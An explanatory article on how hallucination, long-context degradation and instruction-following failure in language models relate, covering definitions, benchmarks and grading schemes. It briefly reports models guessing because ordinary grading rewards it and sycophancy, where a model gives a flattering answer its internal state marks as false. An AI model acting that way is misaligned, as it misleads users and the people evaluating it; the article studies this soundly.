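# How hallucination, long-context degradation and instruction-following failure in language models are related

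## The three failures and the ways they could be related

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots, coding agents and search assistants run on such models, and all of them fail in three familiar ways. Hallucination is output that presents a false claim, or one its source does not support, as true. Long-context degradation is a drop in performance as the input or conversation grows, even though the task gets no harder. An instruction-following failure is output that breaks a requirement the user set and the model could have met, such as a word limit.

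Researchers often study these problems separately. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats failure to follow many instructions at once and degradation over long conversations as separate issues. But a single bad reply can show more than one of these problems, so it is natural to suspect a common cause. Whether that suspicion is right depends on which of at least five meanings of "related" is intended. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and an example to apply them to.

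### How a model reads and writes

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the sequence "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the model's own output becomes part of its input. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. No step in this process checks whether the sentences are true, though developers can add a search tool or a checker.

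There is more than one way to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so an identical input always yields an identical reply. Most systems sample instead: they draw a token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the likely candidates. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the software divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

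pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidate words, the top word has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of τ = 1, about 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely. A low temperature makes output more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. If a false continuation has the highest score, the model will select it nearly every time at a low temperature.

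A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next token, and its context window is the most text it can hold. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and describes how each reply becomes part of a later input. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for every model in the company's latest line-up as of November 2026, enough for a thick manual and a long conversation about it. A model may not use all of that text well, and Anthropic warns in *Context windows* that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

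Most current models use attention to draw on that text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, a network design with attention as its central operation. At its current position in the text, the network computes a list of numbers called the query. For each token it can look back to, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a matching score, scales the scores down by a constant, and converts them into weights with the same exponential formula as above. The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, so tokens that match the query contribute a lot and the rest contribute little.

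The weights sum to one, so every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one token states a length limit and scores 5, while all the others score 0. Among 100 others it gets a weight of 0.60; among 10,000 it gets 0.015. A trained model can offset this with larger gaps between scores, and it runs many attention operations in parallel, so this arithmetic does not predict how any real system behaves. But it makes it plausible that context length alone could do harm.

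Operators usually put their standing rules in a system prompt, which the software places before the user's first message. The network processes the system prompt as tokens in the same sequence as that message. The model follows the rules only to the extent that training made compliant continuations probable, because no separate mechanism enforces them.

That training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. A model at this stage continues text but may not follow the instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a user asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on tens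 or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses.

Developers then usually train the model to favour whichever of two replies people or other models judge to be better. The preferred reply may still be a bad one. In one pair from a dataset that Jurafsky and Martin excerpt, the winning reply claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". A last stage rewards replies that pass an automatic check. For mathematics, the check tests whether the answer is right. For instruction following, it may test only form, such as length or the presence of a keyword, in which case a false reply in the right format earns the full reward.

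### A bad reply at turn 40

Suppose a company runs a support assistant on such a model. The system prompt contains a long product manual and some rules: answer only from the manual, use at most three bullet points, and say so when the manual doesn't contain the answer. At turn 40 of a conversation, a customer asks how to get a refund. The manual explains the procedure but gives no deadline. The assistant replies with five bullet points, and in one of them it tells the customer to apply within 30 days.

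The five bullets are an instruction-following failure. Anyone can confirm this by counting them, without opening the manual, and it would still be a failure if every word were true. The deadline is a hallucination. It is a faithfulness error because the text the model was using does not support it, and a fabrication because it is a specific answer to a question the manual does not answer. Whether it is also a factuality error depends on facts outside the conversation. If the company has a 30-day rule on its website, the sentence is true but still unfaithful to the manual. The deadline is also an instruction-following failure, because the assistant broke two of the rules by going beyond the manual and not admitting that the manual did not cover the question.

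Long-context degradation is a difference between performance in a short context and in a long one, so a single reply cannot show it, even when the mistake comes late in the conversation. Testing whether length mattered requires asking the same question at turn 1, with the same manual and rules. If the assistant then gives three bullets and admits that the manual has no deadline, something about the intervening 39 turns probably made the difference. If it still gives five bullets and 30 days, it handles this question badly even without the earlier turns.

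Comparing turn 1 with turn 40 takes many repeated runs, because sampled replies vary by chance. Suppose the assistant exceeds the bullet limit 30 percent of the time, however long the conversation is. A single pair of runs then has a 21 percent chance (0.7 × 0.3) of showing a reply within the limit at turn 1 and one over it at turn 40, even though length has no effect.

The comparison also has to account for what the extra turns contain. The customer may have asked for fuller answers, or earlier replies may have run to five bullets and set a pattern. Either could explain the result, whatever the number of tokens. Replacing the extra turns with neutral text of the same length would help separate these explanations from the effect of length. Since the manual is already present at turn 1, the comparison tests only the length of the conversation. To test the length of the manual, one could cut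 it down to the pages on refunds and ask again.

### Five relations and the evidence for each

Two failures can overlap by definition, as they do in the invented deadline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case, in which the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and requested a date only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Each reply is false and ignores the condition in the request. To establish overlap, a researcher applies both definitions to the same replies and counts how many fall under both. The researcher can't infer from this count what happens inside the model. Overlap can also mislead later research, because if two tests both penalise invented answers, their scores will move together partly because they score the same mistakes.

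Two failures can also share a cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one such cause may be how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, and a developer who optimises for these tests may end up with a model that guesses. The same tendency would lead the support assistant to break the rule about admitting when the manual doesn't contain the answer, but it would not explain the five bullets.

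Researchers can test for a shared cause by changing the suspected cause and measuring whether both failure rates change, for example by training two copies of a model under different grading schemes. Even a clear result would not show that either failure causes the other. If the length of the conversation caused both the extra bullets and the deadline, software that trimmed the reply to three bullets could still leave the deadline in it.

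Some hallucinations may also have a different cause from the other failures. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors after pretraining for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. The argument does not depend on a long input or a failure to follow instructions. It applies to models that have only been pretrained, and later training may teach them to abstain, but it identifies the statistics of the training data as one source of hallucination.

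A stronger claim is that one failure leads to another. This is possible in principle because a model's mistakes become part of the context for what it writes next. During pretraining, each prediction is based on the correct text so far, a practice known as teacher forcing, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. In use, the model continues from its own output, including any errors. Suppose the manual supports only three points about refunds and the assistant has begun a fourth bullet. It may invent a deadline to fill it. A researcher could test this by forcing three bullets in half of the runs and five in the other half, keeping everything else the same, and counting the unsupported claims. Finding more inventions in five-bullet replies in ordinary logs would be much weaker evidence, since a difficult question might produce both the extra bullets and the inventions. A positive result in the experiment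 also wouldn't show whether the reverse happens, where the model invents a policy and then needs extra bullets to explain it.

Long-context degradation is hard to fit into a claim that one failure causes another. If performance is measured as the share of replies without invented facts, then a fall in performance as the context gets longer is the same thing as a rise in hallucination, and it makes little sense to call one the cause of the other. The length itself could be a cause, or something that comes with it, such as a smaller attention weight on the relevant passage.

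The failures can also trade off, so that reducing one increases another. A developer who fixes the five-bullet answer by rewarding correct format might get an assistant that always writes three bullets, even when the manual doesn't have three things to offer. A stricter rule about admitting when the manual has no answer might stop the assistant from inventing deadlines but also make it withhold answers that the manual does contain. Showing a trade-off requires measuring both failures on the same model before and after the remedy. The result applies only to that remedy. A different one might reduce the first failure without increasing the second, and the two may still have a common cause.

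The last relation is correlation across models, where models that are bad at one task tend to be bad at the other. It is the easiest to check, because it takes only scores for a good number of models on two tests, but it supports the fewest conclusions. Better training in general could lower both failure rates without any specific link between them. Suppose one model breaks the format in 40 percent of its replies and invents facts in 40 percent, another does each in 10 percent, and the two failures occur independently within each model. The first model is worse at both, yet for either model, knowing that a reply breaks the format gives no information about whether it contains an invented fact. Two failures can also share a cause that this correlation doesn't reveal. If long conversations doubled both failure rates in every model, length would be a shared cause, but a comparison of models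 at a single length could miss it.

These distinctions matter for "output drift" because people use the word "drift" for all three failures. *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, uses it for memory errors that include confabulation. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "context drift" for the gradual loss or distortion of information during a conversation, and notes that other researchers write of "instruction drift" when a model strays from its goal. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* defines "intent drift" in explicit contrast to hallucination. A single label might be harmless, and a single remedy might even work, if the failures had one cause. Otherwise, an operator who learns that the support assistant has "drifted" by turn 40 cannot tell whether to shorten the conversation, enforce the bullet limit in software or check each claim against the manual.

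## How hallucination is defined and measured

An operator who checks the support assistant's claims against the manual will count different hallucinations from one who checks them against the company's website. Published hallucination rates differ for similar reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's blog post announcing its model GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent and a few hours later gave 2 percent. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a rate of 51 percent. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure. To interpret either number, a reader needs to know what the testers counted as a hallucination and what total they divided the count by.

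### False or unsupported

Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the simplest definition in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai: a hallucination is false information that a language model outputs. Kalai and colleagues add that the falsehood must be plausible, which excludes gibberish. Both definitions depend only on facts about the world, so every hallucination is a factuality error, and detecting one requires a reliable source of facts.

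An older definition comes from research on tasks such as summarisation, where the model always had a source text. According to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), hallucination there meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Researchers called it intrinsic if it contradicted the source and extrinsic if the source neither supported nor contradicted it. Suppose an assistant answering from a product manual says the refund deadline is 30 days. If the manual says 14 days, the error is intrinsic. If the manual gives no deadline, the answer is an extrinsic hallucination, even if the company's website confirms it.

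The meaning of "extrinsic" changed when chatbots began answering without a source text. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, and Cossio (2025) uses it in much the same way in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. But the training data and reality are different standards, because training data contains errors and goes out of date. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework that has only the training standard and defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution the training documents come from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

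*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hallucination tests, separates factuality from hallucination. It defines factuality as correctness according to an outside authority, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data (extrinsic) or its input (intrinsic). One of its examples concerns the latest Summer Olympics. Suppose a model's training data ends in 2023 and a user asks it in 2025 where the latest Summer Games took place. If it answers Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games. But the answer agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues would call it a factuality error and not a hallucination. A true statement can also be a hallucination, if it is inconsistent with the text the model was given.

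Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factual error because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge, while giving it current documents can correct outdated facts. The distinction is hard to apply because outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data, so they cannot check whether a false answer agrees with it. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia and assuming that most advanced models were trained on it.

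### When a broken instruction counts as a hallucination

Huang and colleagues propose a much broader taxonomy. One branch, factuality hallucination, covers claims that contradict known facts, such as Thomas Edison inventing the telephone, and claims that nobody can verify, such as the Eiffel Tower's construction wiping out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The other branch, faithfulness hallucination, has three types:

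- Instruction inconsistency is an unintended departure from a harmless instruction. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris.
- Context inconsistency is a conflict with text the user supplied. A passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to the mountains.
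- Logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the output. The model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

The reply about Paris is true, and it counts as a hallucination only because the user asked for something else. Under this taxonomy, many instruction-following failures are therefore hallucinations by definition. Benchmarks can have the same overlap. For example, the Hallucinations Leaderboard includes tests of instruction following.

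Some long-context degradation also falls under the taxonomy. If a model answers correctly from a five-page manual but contradicts the same passage in a 500-page one, each additional error is a context inconsistency. Degradation can also lower a model's score without hallucination, as when the model fails to find the passage and reports this, so that its answer contains no false or unsupported claim.

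Narrower definitions exclude most of this, as the support assistant's reply at turn 40 shows:

| Definition of hallucination | Five bullets instead of three | "Apply within 30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| False information (Horokh and Rizzo) | No | Only if the company has no such rule |
| Unfaithful to the source (older usage) | No | Yes, extrinsic |
| Factuality or faithfulness hallucination (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, instruction inconsistency | Yes, instruction inconsistency; also a factuality hallucination if false |
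| Inconsistent with input or training data (Bang and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes, intrinsic |

Some of these entries involve judgment. Huang and colleagues illustrate context inconsistency with a contradiction, but the manual doesn't contradict the deadline. The deadline fits better under instruction inconsistency, because the assistant was told to answer only from the manual. Bang and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as content that the input contradicts or does not support, so the deadline is extrinsic in the older usage but intrinsic in theirs. The tests they recommend for intrinsic hallucination check whether content agrees with a text, not whether the reply follows the required format. A very literal reader could still count the extra bullets, because the bullet limit is also part of the input.

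Under the broad taxonomy, a finding that hallucination and instruction-following failure go together would therefore be partly true by definition.

### Closed-book questions with a penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, checks a model's answers against facts about the world (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Software drafts questions from authoritative publications, then rewrites or discards those that are ambiguous, too easy or dependent on the wording of one source. This produced 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, each with a short, exact answer. The model must answer from memory, without documents or a search tool. Its prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

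Another model then sorts the responses into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain goes down as not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three main scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

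hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it indicates how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ranges from −100 to 100.

Two of Anthropic's models show how the scores interact. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2 percent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4 percent and a hallucination rate of 63.6 percent. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

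| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 672 | 654 |
| Not correct | 328 | 346 |
| Wrong | 0.726 × 328 ≈ 238 | 0.636 × 346 ≈ 220 |
| Index | 67.2 − 23.8 = 43.4 | 65.4 − 22.0 = 43.4 |

The newer model answers more questions, 18 more correctly and 18 more incorrectly, so its index score is the same. The comparison is slightly imprecise because Anthropic's servers pass requests flagged for safety to other Claude models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this for Fable 5 in about 8 percent of the tasks in its wider test suite, mostly scientific questions.

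Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions and got about a quarter of those attempts wrong (238 out of 934), even though its hallucination rate was 72.6 percent. In PreciseWikiQA, a test with short questions, Bang and colleagues calculate the rate from attempts, dividing wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not refuse. Both calculations are called "hallucination rate".

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with those above. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on the new set, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12 percent of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent (12/21). Two Gemini 4 models from Google have the lowest hallucination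 rates, at 4 percent, but neither is among the top three for accuracy or net score. The next lowest rate, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, which suggests that a model can have a low rate without knowing very much.

The index also has a loophole, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. All 36 attempted at least 42 percent of the questions.

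### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer may mix thirty true statements with five false ones, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Min and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each one. Wei and colleagues extended the approach to more topics in 2024 with LongFact. Bang and colleagues use the same procedure in LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens.

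LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. A language model sets aside refusals and breaks each remaining reply into claims. A sentence saying that the Japanese Empress's flag has a chrysanthemum design on a white background becomes two claims, one about the design and one about the background. For each claim, software searches for relevant Wikipedia pages, splits them into 256-token passages and selects the five that most closely match the claim. A language model then judges whether these passages support the claim.

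Precision is the share of claims that are supported. A reply could get a perfect precision score by making one safe claim and stopping, so Bang and colleagues also measure recall at 32, which is the number of supported claims divided by 32, and combine the two scores in a harmonic mean. If a reply makes 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 16, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its combined score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. A reply with a single supported claim has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.03, so its combined score is 0.06. Because the combined score favours longer answers, up to a point, anyone comparing hallucination in short and long replies should look at precision separately.

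The automatic verdicts matched human judgments in only 76.8 percent of cases, so a small gap between two models' scores may not reflect a real difference. A claim without support may still be true, since Wikipedia may not mention it.

### Asking about things that are not there

A simpler way to catch fabrication is to give the model a document and ask it questions one at a time, including some that the document does not answer. For example, the tester might ask for the refund deadline when the document does not give one. Any specific answer to an unanswerable question is a fabrication, so the tester does not need to research the facts. The answerable questions measure grounding, and they are necessary because a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score. The RIKER study of question answering over documents, for example, reports grounding and fabrication separately.

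Bang and colleagues built a version without documents. They recombined parts of real names to make 8,000 questions about non-existent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. They also had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products. They asked various models to describe these things and counted how often the reply described them as if they were real.

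GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted 66 percent of the recombined names but only 19 percent of the made-up businesses, events and products. Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, accepted 11 and 2 percent. Its lower rates came at least partly from a general tendency to refuse questions. On PreciseWikiQA, where every question has an answer, it refused 57 percent of the questions, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o.

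Error rates for answers from memory and answers from a source can also change by different amounts. Google DeepMind (2025) reports separate scores in its FACTS tests for answers from a supplied document, from memory and from web search. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55 percent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test and 35 percent lower on the memory test.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

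AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers to counter the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues identified in ordinary grading. If a model has a 40 percent chance of being right, a guess scores 0.4 points on average when wrong answers aren't penalised. With a one-point penalty, the guess loses 0.2 points on average (0.4 − 0.6), so abstaining is better.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this into a rule. A test should state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is then

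q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A target of 50 percent gives a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, and a target of 90 percent gives a penalty of nine. The choice can decide which model wins. Without a penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5. With a penalty of one they tie, and with a penalty of nine the same responses would put Fable 5 ahead, at −1.33 points per question against −1.47. That last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models might have abstained more often had they known the price of an error. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the instructions.

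They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the instruction-following test IFEval, gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much as long as the tests that determine a model's reputation still reward guessing. Access to a search engine does not remove this incentive, because a guess can still earn credit when the search fails to settle the question.

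The argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to score well. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage guessing. In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations to both accuracy-based evaluation and next-word prediction.

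### Why a knowledge gap is not the whole explanation

Language models sometimes give false answers even when they have the facts they need, so hallucination can't be defined only as a lack of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, can be read off the question, so neither more facts nor a search engine would have helped. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before replying, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Part of the difficulty may be that the models receive the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as single letters.

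Huang and colleagues describe another case, sycophancy, in which a model gives an answer that pleases the user even though its internal activations indicate that the answer is false. They attribute this partly to training on human preferences, because both people and the models used in their place to judge replies sometimes prefer a flattering reply to a true one.

A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain instead of hallucinating. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of the improvement must have come from the model guessing less. In 2025, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro had wider factual coverage than earlier models but the same 88 percent hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

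Training on the manual could not teach the support assistant a deadline that the manual does not contain. The relevant test is whether the assistant detects that the deadline is missing and reports this. If the manual did give a deadline of 14 days and the assistant still answered 30, the question would be why the model failed to use a fact in its context.

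## How long-context degradation is defined and measured

If a manual gives a refund deadline of 14 days and a support assistant answers 30, the length of the assistant's context may be the cause. To measure long-context degradation, researchers have to choose which text to lengthen and what counts as performance, and then find a way to keep the task's difficulty fixed, which has proved the hardest part.

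### Four kinds of length

Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* that "long-context" is now used for very different tasks, from finding one planted sentence to summarising a book. The extra text can also come from different sources. The support assistant's manual might run to 500 pages instead of five. Its conversation with the customer might last 40 turns, which adds its own earlier replies and any mistakes in them. Or the customer might ask for a long answer, in which case the instructions get further back as the answer grows.

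The fourth kind is text that doesn't fit in the context window. Software may drop the oldest turns to make room, so the model never receives them. If the refund rule was in one of those turns, even a model that processed long texts perfectly would do no better.

A task with a long source doesn't always require a long context. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes long-input tasks, where a lot of material is available, from long contexts, where the model reads all of it at once. For example, a program that lets the assistant open only the refund chapter keeps the context short. The paper calls a context long when it approaches a significant fraction of the window of leading models, which it puts at about 256,000 tokens or more. By that standard, most of the losses described below occur in short contexts.

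### Missed information, worse reasoning and lost coherence

A longer context can harm an assistant's output in at least three ways. The assistant may miss the sentence that gives the 14-day refund limit. It may find the sentence but reason badly, and tell a customer who bought something on 3 May that a refund is still possible on 18 May. Or its output may become incoherent, contradicting itself or repeating endlessly.

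To test for missed information, researchers usually plant a fact and check whether the model's answer contains it. But they can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model missed the fact or misused it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore requires models to cite the sentence that supports the answer. A wrong answer with the right citation points to a reasoning problem. Researchers can also have the model recite the evidence word for word in a separate run.

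Coherence has no standard measure. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* tracked it over conversations of up to 200 turns, each with 400 to 800 words of distracting text. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10, and software measured how similar the latest summary was to an early one. The researchers also counted how many of 12 facts and rules from the start of the conversation the model's replies were still consistent with. The models performed much better than expected, but the test was easier than one where a rule appears once and then goes unmentioned for 40 turns. At every turn, the models had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on those facts, so their replies probably kept restating them.

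*Context Rot* (2025) uses a more objective measure. Its publisher, Chroma, works on retrieval for AI applications and so has some commercial interest in the subject. Models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words that were identical except for one, such as "apples" among many instances of "apple". The score depends on how many single-character edits are needed to turn the output into the original, adjusted for length. Chroma also checked whether the output had the right number of words and the odd word in the right place.

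Every model got worse as the list grew. Some repeated the common word until they hit the output limit, a type of failure the RIKER study also records. Qwen3-8B, copying 5,000 words that were nearly all "golden", instead wrote repeatedly that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Because the input and output grow together in this task, the results can't separate the effect of input length from that of output length. The failures also count as instruction-following failures, since the prompt asks for an exact copy.

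### From a planted fact to harder searches

The oldest common test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The model is given a long text with one unrelated sentence, the needle, inserted into it, and must answer a question about that sentence. Models soon scored almost perfectly, partly because the question and the needle usually share words, so a model can find the needle by matching those words.

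In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) added tasks with several needles and tasks that require following chains of references or aggregating information. They tested 17 models on 13 tasks. Every model had a claimed context length of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all did well on the plain needle test, but only half performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens.

*NoLiMa* (2025) keeps the single needle but removes most of the words it shares with the question. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 percent in short contexts to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. *NoLiMa* defines a model's effective length as the longest context in which it keeps at least 85 percent of its short-context score. That threshold is about 84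 percent accuracy for GPT-4o, so its effective length was below 32,000 tokens, although its claimed window was at least 128,000. Accuracy recovered when the question and the needle shared words. Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of the question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures that knowledge as well as retrieval.

Longer tasks are often harder, so a lower score on a longer input does not always indicate long-context degradation. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave nine models software tasks that required up to eight levels of dependent repairs. Between the first level and the eighth, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the average score fell from 83.4 to 23.1 percent. Length alone does not explain the drop, because the score also fell with depth among runs of similar length, and it kept falling after level four, when most of the growth in length had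 already occurred.

Search agents raise the same problem, because harder questions take longer to research. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) partly addresses it by grouping searches by how much the model had struggled. Within these groups, longer searches still generally ended more often with the model giving up or offering an uncertain wrong answer, long before the context window was full.

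### Same question, more text

Chroma's main experiments keep the question and needle fixed and add only irrelevant text. One question asks for the best writing advice the user got from a college classmate. The researchers checked that the haystack, a collection of Paul Graham essays, contained no answer, and wrote eight needles that resembled the question to different degrees. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths with the needle in 11 positions.

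Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The better models could answer these harder questions in short contexts, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Adding one distractor, such as a sentence about the best tip from a college *professor*, lowered accuracy, and four distractors lowered it further. All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when the essays were intact, a result Chroma doesn't explain.

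In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past chats, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300). All did better with only the relevant parts. The gap may not be due to length alone, because models had to search the full history for the answer, and it sometimes contained misleading passages. Models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that certain dates were missing from the chat when they were there, while GPT models often gave confident wrong answers when the needle test included distractors. Both failures lower an accuracy score equally, so two models with equal degradation can have very different hallucination rates.

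### When the model can recite the evidence

Chroma's results don't show whether models fail to find the needle or fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second possibility in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, plus a simple task of adding three variables from a list of 50. They split each problem into evidence and question and inserted filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted the recital as a success only if every token was correct.

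With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than without filler. Errors on the other 30 problems could explain at most three of those points. Recitation is still an indirect check, because a model that can recite the evidence on request may not use it properly while solving the problem.

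To remove the distraction of the essays, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell, by at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens. It also fell when they moved the evidence next to the question and put the blank space before both, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it at all but the evidence and the question stayed just as far apart. The table gives accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens:

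| Task | Llama, none | Llama, masked | Mistral, none | Mistral, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

A remedy they tested supports their interpretation. The model first recited the relevant evidence, then solved the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent it scored without filler.

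Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9 to 85 percent, but some larger models lost very little. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 1 in general knowledge and none in adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points in general knowledge, which would leave it at 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so the drop probably reflects a failure to give valid answers rather than worse reasoning. The researchers did not run the recital check on these models, which sometimes refused to recite. The claim that accuracy falls despite perfect retrieval therefore rests on two small models from 2024.

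### Length or competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenges the claim that length alone causes the degradation. Liu placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, for example random numbers. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B still found the code 96 to 99 percent of the time at full length. When Liu masked the same neutral text, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 percent. Because masking itself lowered accuracy, it is not a clean way to measure the effect of length. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking leaves between positions, which models never encounter in training.

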